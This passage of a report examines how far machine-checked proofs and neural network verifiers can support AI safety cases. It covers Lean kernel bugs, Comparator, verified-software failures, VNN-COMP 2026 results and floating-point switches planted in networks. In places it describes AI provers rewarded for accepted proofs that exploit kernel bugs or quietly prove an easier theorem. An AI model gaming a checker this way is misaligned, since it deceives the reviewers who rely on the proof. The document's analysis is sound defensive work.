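Lean's developers built Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions, where entrants have a reason to cheat. The person who wants a theorem proved writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof, and the other party submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate hostile code from the rest of the machine, and exports the finished proof as plain data. It then checks outside the sandbox that the theorem and every definition behind it match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

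The export step wrote Hanson's malformed number out as text, which turned it into an ordinary number, so the proof no longer worked. The list of permitted axioms would also exclude the Trail of Bits proof. But Comparator can't fix a faulty kernel, and it accepted the Collatz disproof, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges.

Lean's *Comparator* page lists the other assumptions. The solution must not be able to escape the sandbox, the challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy, and the user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, since that could have let it tamper with the challenge. Comparator also doesn't check whether the challenge states the intended theorem, so a correct proof of the wrong statement will pass.

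Lean's official advice has changed as more of these failures have been found. An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference named only Comparator as the gold standard for checking suspicious proofs. The current version, *Validating a Lean Proof*, adds external checkers and recommends a "paranoid" setting, which runs several independent kernels, for proofs that may be malicious.

The proof-checking service described in Axiom Math's *verify proof* trusts the Lean environment to behave correctly so that it can check proofs at scale. The company says that a creative adversary could fool the service, that it doesn't expect to change this, and that people with untrusted code should also use slower tools. This is a sensible choice for sorting through large numbers of proof attempts, as long as nobody later cites the fast check's result in a safety case as if it had come from a slower tool.

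### More kernels, and kernels with proofs of their own

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for kernels, listed 36 entries in late November 2026 and ran them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine entries accepted at least one, while the official kernel and nanoda accepted none. These tests help weed out careless implementations, but all 97 proofs exploit errors that somebody has already thought of, and Carneiro argued that the dangerous bugs are in places nobody has considered.

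The 36 entries are also not all independent, because several are versions of the same program. The Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Lean4Lean as derived directly from the official kernel, probably sharing some of its bugs, and "not really an independent implementation". The Collatz bug confirmed this. The proposition bug is more troubling because nanoda, a separate implementation, also had it. Aviation and nuclear engineering have long faced the problem of how much credit to give to checkers that may share faults.

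Each added kernel makes an attacker's job harder, because a single proof has to pass all of them. Kumar's example shows that this is possible when the kernels' flaws happen to overlap, but not how often they will.

The most ambitious defence is to prove that the kernel is correct. Lean now ships with two verified kernels, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), along with Lean4Lean, which is partly verified. Carneiro reports that, while working on Lean4Lean, he has already found one soundness bug by trying to prove the code correct. A proof of correctness can reach cases that testing misses because it has to cover every case, including those the programmer forgot.

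A verified kernel still has a trusted base. Lean's logic has to be consistent, and the proof of the kernel may be worthless if the checker that accepted it has a bug. A kernel written in Lean also depends on Lean's runtime, where Selsam's third bug was, and a proof about the kernel's code wouldn't normally cover the runtime. Running a second kernel on different software addresses this problem better than more proof would. Verified kernels may also handle fewer proofs. In the arena, con-leche returned no verdict on 9 of the 247 tests with a settled right answer, including one very large valid proof. This is a minor drawback in a safety case, since a result of "unknown" doesn't mislead anyone about whether a proof is valid.

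### The wager on a 48-hour fake

In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether these defences would hold. They bet on whether, within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result that passes Comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and is found to be flawed only after at least 48 hours. The flaw can come from a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem statement.

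The person betting that it will happen has a background in formal methods and cybersecurity. He argues that AI companies want tasks a computer can grade automatically, and theorem proving is close to ideal, so they will reward models in training for producing proofs that Lean accepts. Such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean would be an exception. He also wonders whether OpenAI's models were asked to look for the kernel bugs they found or came across them while trying to earn a reward. He has learned from security work not to assume that any list of attacks is complete, since some exploit the physics of the memory chip.

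His opponent, who writes and reviews Lean extensions professionally, also thinks that people will find more soundness bugs and that some models will cheat. But he is betting that the people who examine the result will catch the cheating. He argues that hacks tend to be brittle and that Lean gives experts many ways to examine a proof. For example, the kernel accepts the false Collatz disproof, but writing its odd type definition as ordinary Lean code immediately produces an error. Once Comparator has exported a proof, experts can also inspect it without running any of the attacker's code. And code that interferes with Lean's normal behaviour has to call distinctive functions, which a reviewer can search for.

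He admits that a small trick buried in an enormous proof would be much harder to find, and models can now produce many millions of lines. He also says he has given less thought to errors in the trusted theorem statement, which count under the terms of the bet.

The Collatz case partly supports each of them. The bug report came three days after Kumar's publication, which is longer than 48 hours. But people who reviewed the file could see the cheat, which Kumar hadn't tried very hard to hide. The optimist probably has the better argument about proofs of famous conjectures, because a sudden disproof of Collatz makes people suspicious and experts will examine it right away.

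In a safety case, by contrast, a proof that a filter blocks all variations of one request will surprise nobody, because it is what the developers hoped for. It may be one of thousands, and two Lean experts are unlikely to spend even an hour on it. The optimist could win the bet comfortably while false proofs of dull but important statements go unnoticed.

### Honest authors and authors rewarded for passing

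*Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user or exploit bugs. For an honest author, it says, the blue check marks are enough in everyday use, and listing the axioms guards against gaps and unwanted assumptions further back in the proof.

Selsam's three bugs all needed deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). The Collatz trick worked only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, and Lean's ordinary front end would have caught it. Someone trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to trigger such bugs by accident. The bugs in the old arithmetic library are a partial exception, because an honest calculation could in principle hit one. Even so, if a careful human team proves a property of the filter in Lean and the list of axioms contains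 nothing unexpected, doubts about the kernel should be among the smallest in the safety case, and much smaller than doubts about whether the theorem states the right property.

Reviewers can't give the same benefit of the doubt to an AI system trained to get proofs accepted. The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, whatever the system was meant to do. Most of these proofs will be fine, and there is no public case of a model slipping a kernel exploit into a proof without being asked, but current models can find such exploits when directed to. After Selsam reported the equality bug, an OpenAI agent turned it into two different proofs of False. If a system can produce a "verified" verdict whether or not the theorem is true, then *t* and *f* are both close to 1 and the verdict is almost no evidence for the theorem. Repeated attempts against the checker weaken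 the evidence further, as in any search that stops at the first pass.

The credit that a safety case gives to an AI-written proof should depend on how the developers checked it. If the AI had an incentive to cheat, a pass from the official kernel alone should count for little. A pass from Comparator should count for a good deal more, provided that people the AI could not influence wrote the challenge file and that Comparator ran up-to-date versions of several kernels, at least one of them verified and at least one independent of Lean's runtime. A false proof could still pass by exploiting a fault in every kernel at once or by escaping from the sandbox, and nobody has a defensible estimate of how likely that is. Eight fixes in a month might mean that the easy bugs are now gone, or that the search for bugs with AI models has only begun.

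Anyone can recheck a formal proof, which is an advantage over most other evidence. If the developers keep the exported proof, they can recheck it after each soundness fix to a kernel, and a proof that exploited the old bug should then fail. Developers who cite a machine-checked proof in a safety case should therefore list the kernels and versions that checked it, and state who will recheck it after the next fix.

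## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker with no bugs would still leave two gaps in a safety case. The specification may not match what its writers intended, and the proof may cover only part of the system that people run. Three teams have looked for bugs in software with machine-checked proofs, and most of those they found came from these gaps.

### Where verified software broke

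Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and each came with a proof that the servers correctly follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, feeding the servers duplicated packets and failed disk operations, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

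Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In Verdi, a client could put a line break inside a request, and the server would run whatever followed it as a separate command. Verdi also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between could lose data. Another bug caused a crash inside a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory on the server trying to help it catch up. The proof was still correct because it didn't cover memory use.

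Three more bugs were in the tools around the verifier. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the message that the prover had crashed, so it reported success for any program, including one that asserted "false". The prover shipped with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. The last two bugs were in specifications.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of searching. Protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement. Bug reports for four widely used unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in a single year, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. A mistake in a verified part survives only if a matching flaw in the specification or the verifier hides it,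 while a mistake in the shim layer can survive without a second flaw. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three verified systems, and no shim bugs were found in it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had earlier found much the same pattern in compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

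One of the 11, CompCert, has a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced faulty output that the assembler then rejected. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of these reports. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in about six years of processor time.

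An empty search is usually weak evidence, but this one is stronger because Csmith had found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler it tested. It would probably have found similar ones in CompCert if they had been there. Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so it couldn't test how CompCert handled those features.

The most recent of the three tests targeted lean-zip, which ten AI agents had built and proved correct in Lean. It is a version of the widely used zlib compression library. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. He described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers (programs that test software with mutated inputs) ran the code 105,823,818 times.

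They found two bugs. One was in Lean's runtime, which adds 24 bytes to the requested length when it sets aside memory for an array. If the length was close to the largest number the machine could hold, the sum wrapped around to about 23 bytes, and the program then tried to read far more data into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow, which affected every version of Lean released up to then. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no theorems about it. The parser used the size given in a file's header without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

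The agent found no memory errors in the compression code that the proofs covered. Gopinathan calls this the remarkable result. It is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the CompCert study because the attack lasted one weekend and had no comparison run on an unverified library. The runtime bug matters more for a safety case than its small share of the code suggests, because every verified Lean program that handles such arrays depends on the same runtime.

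### Statements that are too easy to prove

Misformalisation means writing a formal statement that differs from the intended one. Suppose the company wants to prove that its filter blocks dangerous requests, and someone writes the specification as "for every request with a danger score above 1, the filter blocks it". If the scoring program gives scores only between 0 and 1, no request meets the condition, so the statement is vacuously true. Lean would accept a proof of it for any filter, including one that blocks nothing, and every step of the proof would be correct.

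One of the specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was almost this simple. A test program for Chapar was meant to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. Instead, it rechecked that the post was there, which it had just established, so the check could never fail.

Their other specification bug was a missing requirement. IronFleet's servers recognised and ignored duplicate requests, but the specification didn't require them to. The testers changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the program still passed verification. In a payment system, a bug with the same effect could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission but didn't regard it as a bug, because they didn't take the property they had proved to include this guarantee. Someone who read only the property's name could easily have assumed that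 it did.

The main lean-zip theorem that Gopinathan quotes also proves less than it seems to. It states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A compressor and decompressor that only copied their input would satisfy this. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

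AI systems that write their own formal statements make the problem worse. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. Jones gives no figures for how often this happens. But if a model is rewarded for accepted proofs and can also choose the theorem, changing the theorem is an easier way to cheat than searching for a kernel bug. Having a person write the statement, as Lean's Comparator tool requires, prevents the swap but doesn't catch that person's mistakes.

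Reviewers can guard against this with little effort by breaking the system on purpose and checking whether the proof still passes. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. On three IronFleet functions, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find a version that ignored duplicates and still passed. For the company's filter, reviewers could replace the classifier with one that lets everything through. If the theorem still holds, it is no evidence of safety. This test can expose a specification that is too weak, but only if someone tries a kind of breakage that it fails to rule out.

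### Guaranteed Safe AI

Many safety claims about AI concern what happens in the world after the system produces an output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes to include those consequences in the proof. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output from it, meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a black box, as long as a gatekeeper lets through only the outputs that pass.

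Dalrymple and colleagues don't demand a full proof every time. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard sets and randomly filled templates |
| 4–5 | Automated attacks, first using only the system's responses, then also its internal states |
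| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | A similar search that also shows how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero in the case of a full proof |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" sets Level 8 as the minimum for strong guarantees. Red-teaming and most current testing fall well below that. The paper's definition of Guaranteed Safe AI is looser, because it also admits guarantees that hold only as computing power goes to infinity. Level 8 seems lenient for a system that faces adversaries. Even if a search has covered 99.9% of the possible requests, an attacker can still choose one from the remaining 0.1%.

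Even a Level 10 proof holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. Using the formula requires a trustworthy value for ε, which is as hard to obtain as the error rate of a fallible checker.

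### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs can't rule out most of the serious threats, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and we have no complete symbolic description of biology or society. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only failures caused by software bugs. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions.

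Dickson's main biological example is a machine that synthesises DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but supports using AI to write verified software.

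This objection is strong against the broad claim that a sequence is harmless, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a narrower claim, that a machine cannot make certain specified pathogens. Checking orders against a list doesn't require simulating bodies, but it offers no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be imprecise and still be sound. For example, a safety argument may only need a model to show that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which doesn't require measuring every detail of the machine's starting state. Ammann adds that a guarantee can fall between certainty and a mere estimate, since it is possible to prove that a probability is at most 1%. Agustín Martínez Suñe made the same point in reply to Dickson, who had described the approach as promising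 failure rates of zero.

The reply works well for temperatures, but a commenter on Ammann's post raised a much harder case by asking how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety under all of them. If the set contains everything a person might do with a chatbot's answer, almost any answer could lead to harm, so the gatekeeper will block nearly everything. If the set is smaller, the real user may do something outside it, and the guarantee would then not apply. Nobody in this exchange shows how to choose a set that avoids both problems.

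Ammann's other defence is to monitor the system while it runs. If observations differ from the model's predictions, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. Developers can also verify the system for a short period of operation and shut it down unless it passes again, which keeps *n* small in the formula above. Both measures suit a machine with a safe state, such as a vehicle that can pull over. They are less useful for a chatbot, because nobody can take back instructions that a user has already read.

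Both sides agree that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world. Ammann credits Guaranteed Safe AI with making its assumptions explicit, so that others can examine them. This helps a safety case because reviewers can raise defeaters against a stated assumption much more easily than against a hidden one. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and Dickson raises a further problem that better modelling wouldn't solve. A customer who receives a proof about a chatbot can't directly tell whether the system answering over the internet is the one in the proof.

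The largest attempt to build these tools has since changed direction. ARIA, a British public research funder, launched its Safeguarded AI programme to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ARIA had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because ordinary AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the needed skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

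Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The programme moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, made cybersecurity its initial focus, and judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. It still aims to model physical systems such as power grids. ARIA attributed the changes to the pace of AI and to politics, not to its critics' arguments, but verified firewalls are close to what Dickson thought formal methods could deliver. He also expected AI to help with proving theorems much sooner than with modelling the world, and lean-zip fits that prediction. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

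### What the company could prove about its filter

Some useful properties of the request filter are easy to state exactly. The company could prove two claims about its ordinary code: that every request goes through the classifier before it reaches the model, and that the filter blocks a request whenever the classifier crashes or returns no score. A proof could rule out a forgotten route around the classifier, such as one for attachments, that a trial with 50,000 typed requests would never reveal. The company could also prove that the filter blocks every request containing a phrase from a fixed list. It could try to prove that the classifier blocks all small variations of one known request, although rounding in the deployed network could undermine that proof.

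None of this establishes that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests get through, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

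The filter is also limited because its only input is the text. A pest controller and a poisoner might send identically worded questions. If "harmful" means that somebody gets hurt as a result, no text-only filter can block one question and pass the other, so even the best possible filter would fail the specification.

The company could define harm by the text alone and let a second AI model judge which requests are harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to include neural components like this. The proof would then show that the filter blocks whatever the judge labels harmful, and a harmful request reworded so that the judge labelled it harmless would get through without violating the theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a stand-in for harm can work well in normal use and fail once something optimises against it, as users do when they keep rewording a blocked request.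 To measure the judge's error rate, the company would have to test it on requests that people had labelled, including ones written to deceive it.

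## Neural network verifiers: how they work and when they were wrong

The company could use a neural network verifier to try to prove that its classifier blocks every small variation of a known harmful request. These programs calculate limits on a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs, so one successful run can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. The best verifiers should in theory never verify a false property, but researchers have caught leading ones doing so, sometimes because of a bug and sometimes because the deployed network rounds numbers differently from the mathematical model that was verified.

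### Bounding and splitting

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose somebody wants to prove that a tiny network computing relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*) outputs less than 1.5 when its one input *x* is between −1 and 1. The property is true, because the output is the absolute value of *x*, which can't exceed 1 in that range.

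The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number with a range. Both relu(*x*) and relu(−*x*) lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct, but it includes values above 1.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The range is too wide because the method bounds each term separately, even though both depend on the same *x*. The sum could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at once.

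Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then relu(*x*) is 0 and relu(−*x*) is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then relu(−*x*) is 0 and relu(*x*) is at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. Since the two halves cover the whole range, the verifier can return "verified". Branch and bound is this procedure on a larger scale. The verifier computes a bound, splits the problem wherever the bound is too loose, and repeats until every part passes, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

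Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. For *x* between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and relu(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these two linear bounds, *x* cancels, leaving an upper bound of exactly 1 without any splitting. Linear bound propagation works this way, carrying formulas in *x* through the network instead of just numerical ranges. In larger networks the resulting bounds are usually not exact, so the strongest tools combine this method with branch and bound.

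Keeping track of *x* also matters when a verifier compares two scores. Aws Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has an example in which one class scores between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0.15 and 0.4. The ranges overlap, so interval verification fails. But if the two scores rise and fall together, the second may always be higher. A verifier that bounds their difference can sometimes prove this.

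For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on neurons, handling the case where a ReLU's input is negative separately from the case where it is positive. Once they have split every ReLU, the network is linear within each case and they can find its true maximum there, so the method is complete in principle. But each neuron can double the number of cases, and 50 neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ of them. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

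Complete verifiers, like incomplete ones, can fail to return an answer when time is limited. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran one of the best, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Although he had trained the classifiers with methods meant to make verification possible, 5% of all runs ended without an answer, as did 14% of the runs for one classifier.

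### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a November report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives the results of the latest round. Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 3,373 problems, with networks for tasks such as avoiding aircraft collisions, classifying images and detecting malware.

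The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives zero for "unknown" or a timeout. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A "verified" answer stands without supporting evidence unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Overall place | Problems solved | Of these, "verified" | Answers listed as wrong |
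|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 1,947 | None |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 1,586 | None |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 254 | 955 |

The last column's heading in the competition report is "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, so the column doesn't measure soundness alone. A tool that correctly finds a violation but fails to document it gets the same penalty as one that verifies a false property, although only the false verification is dangerous in a safety case.

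Agate probably made few false verifications, if any. Its developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute bug garbled the counterexamples Agate wrote out. On one benchmark, other tools refuted 662 properties and Agate had 661 wrong answers, as we would expect if it found nearly all the violations but recorded them badly. NeuralSAT and nnenum are harder to judge. The same benchmark accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers and 54 of nnenum's 58, but the published totals don't show how many were false verifications and how many were bad counterexamples.

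The column can also be too low, because a false verification goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. This could easily happen with SobolBox, which searches for a network's most extreme outputs and answers "verified" if the ones it finds satisfy the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet only two of SobolBox's answers were marked wrong. On a benchmark of image generators, it got credit for verifying nine properties, while no other tool managed more than eight. The ninth property may well be true, but SobolBox got the same credit for finding no counterexample as it would have for a proof. NNV and its successor n2v can also use a method with only probabilistic guarantees, and the scoring rules don't distinguish those results from proofs either.

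ACT's best result is more puzzling, because it "verified" all 200 properties in a benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers with the same basic design as language models), while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, verified 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the problems for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. In 2023 a verifier called Marabou also scored 100% on this benchmark, but *SoundnessBench* reports that the result was unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT may have made a real advance, but on a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers it verified only 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127, so its perfect score on transformers needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

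The penalty is also milder than it looks. If a tool answers "verified" and other tools have a probability *p* of refuting it, its expected score is 10(1 − *p*) − 150*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1 in 16. A tool could therefore gain points by guessing on hard problems if its guesses were refuted rarely enough. Nobody has suggested that any team did this. But a safety case that cites a tool's competition rank relies on scoring rules that can reward guessing, which is a risk the company shouldn't take.

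### Hiding counterexamples on purpose

*SoundnessBench* tests for false verification more directly, with 206 counterexamples that its creators planted in 26 networks.

Hiding the counterexamples was difficult. Most verifiers begin with a quick attack, and if it finds a counterexample, they never run the code that constructs proofs. For each property, the researchers picked a random point within the permitted range but some distance from the original input. They trained the network to misclassify that point by only a small margin, because larger margins made the point easier for attacks to find. At the same time, they trained the network to correctly classify any inputs an attack found.

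These two aims conflict, and correcting the network for one attack often undid its corrections for earlier ones. So the researchers kept the attacks from several recent rounds and trained on them together. Afterwards they ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted counterexample it found. They also mixed in ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of its creators also work on α,β-CROWN, so they were reporting bugs in their own tool.

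VNN-COMP 2026 included a new edition with 60 problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples with one standard attack, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The counterexamples were therefore hidden well enough to escape simple attacks but not the strongest search. NeuralSAT had eight answers marked wrong, and α,β-CROWN had one.

A verifier that passes this test has avoided the bugs that these networks can trigger. The networks vary in design, but the researchers trained them for an unusual purpose, and none of them is the company's classifier.

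### A verifier written by AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly running Opus 4.8. It scored 2,278.6 points in the main track, against α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and had no wrong answers listed. It came first on the new SoundnessBench problems. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older Stony Brook tool, which came eleventh.

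How much trust this record justifies depends on how many chances Vibecheck had to be wrong. A verifier can only issue a false proof when the property is false, so Vibecheck's 1,947 "verified" answers don't measure those chances. α,β-CROWN refuted 1,182 properties in the main track, but Vibecheck found its own counterexamples for nearly as many, and a tool that already has a counterexample won't issue a false proof.

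False properties for which Vibecheck found no counterexample are more revealing, because it could have "proved" them. Comparing the two tools' results on each benchmark suggests there were about 22 such cases: 14 with traffic signs, 6 in SoundnessBench and 2 with malware. Vibecheck left all of them undecided. Zero false proofs in 22 cases is compatible with a false verification rate above 10%. The count of 22 may also overstate the evidence, because Vibecheck could have run out of time on many of them.

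The competition problems were also available before the tools were due, so any developer could test a tool on them and fix whatever went wrong. A coding agent can do this thousands of times. If it fixes only the errors that the public problems reveal, the final program may make no errors on those problems and still contain other bugs. Any search that stops once its result passes a check has the same weakness.

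None of this is a reason to trust Vibecheck less than a human-written tool with the same record. α,β-CROWN has had years of use and many more people working on it, and researchers still found bugs in it. Vibecheck looks useful as a second opinion, particularly when it agrees with a tool that uses different code. But competition results alone shouldn't persuade a reviewer to accept a verdict about a safety-critical filter from either Vibecheck or the competition's winner.

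### When the deployed network does different arithmetic

Rounding can make even a bug-free verifier's result wrong for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference the implementation gap.

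A 32-bit floating-point number can represent 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly, but the next number it can represent is 2²⁴ + 2. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives a result that rounds back down to 2²⁴. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues built this sum into a network that recognises handwritten digits and used the result as a switch. In the environment they targeted, the switch changed the network's predictions, and accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% with the same images and weights. A verifier working in 64-bit arithmetic computes 1 for the switch and reports that the bad behaviour can't occur, although a 32-bit computer will produce it every time.

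They also built three switches that respond to the order in which a computer adds numbers. One adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number, then subtracts it. If the computer works from left to right, the answer is 512. If it starts with the large number, each 1 is lost to rounding and the answer is 0. They tested ten verifier set-ups, some of which used the same tool on different hardware or at a different precision.

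| Attack | What sets off the bad behaviour | Deployment set-ups where it occurred | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | A different number format | Every one with the targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | A different order of addition, in a sum that is easy for verifiers to bound | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | A large number added before many small fractions | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
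| Order3 | A large number added before most of 512 ones | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The order of addition can depend on details that few people would think to record, such as how many images the network processes at once. With one software library on a GPU (a processor that does many calculations in parallel), the Order1 network had 98.11% accuracy when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

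These attacks only work if someone builds the switch into the network. Ordinary networks don't contain one, and rounding usually changes their scores only slightly. Order3 never activated in any environment that Szász and colleagues tried, so its ten misses are failures of the guarantee more than evidence of a practical threat. The precision attack is much more realistic, because developers often run networks in a different number format from the one they tested. A company that trained its own classifier has less reason to worry about these attacks than one that downloaded a classifier from a stranger.

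Even an honest developer has to worry about rounding when two scores are close. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who caused inputs to be misclassified just by changing the order of operations. Ordinary rounding is unlikely to matter if the verifier proves that the score for "block" always beats the score for "let through" by at least 0.3, but it might matter if the proved margin is 0.00001.

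VNN-COMP has had the same problem. In earlier years, a counterexample could break the input limits by a small tolerance and still count. One tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, inputs must meet the limits exactly. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's "verified" result. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the reference computer they use to settle disputes also rounds.

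### Repairs and their costs

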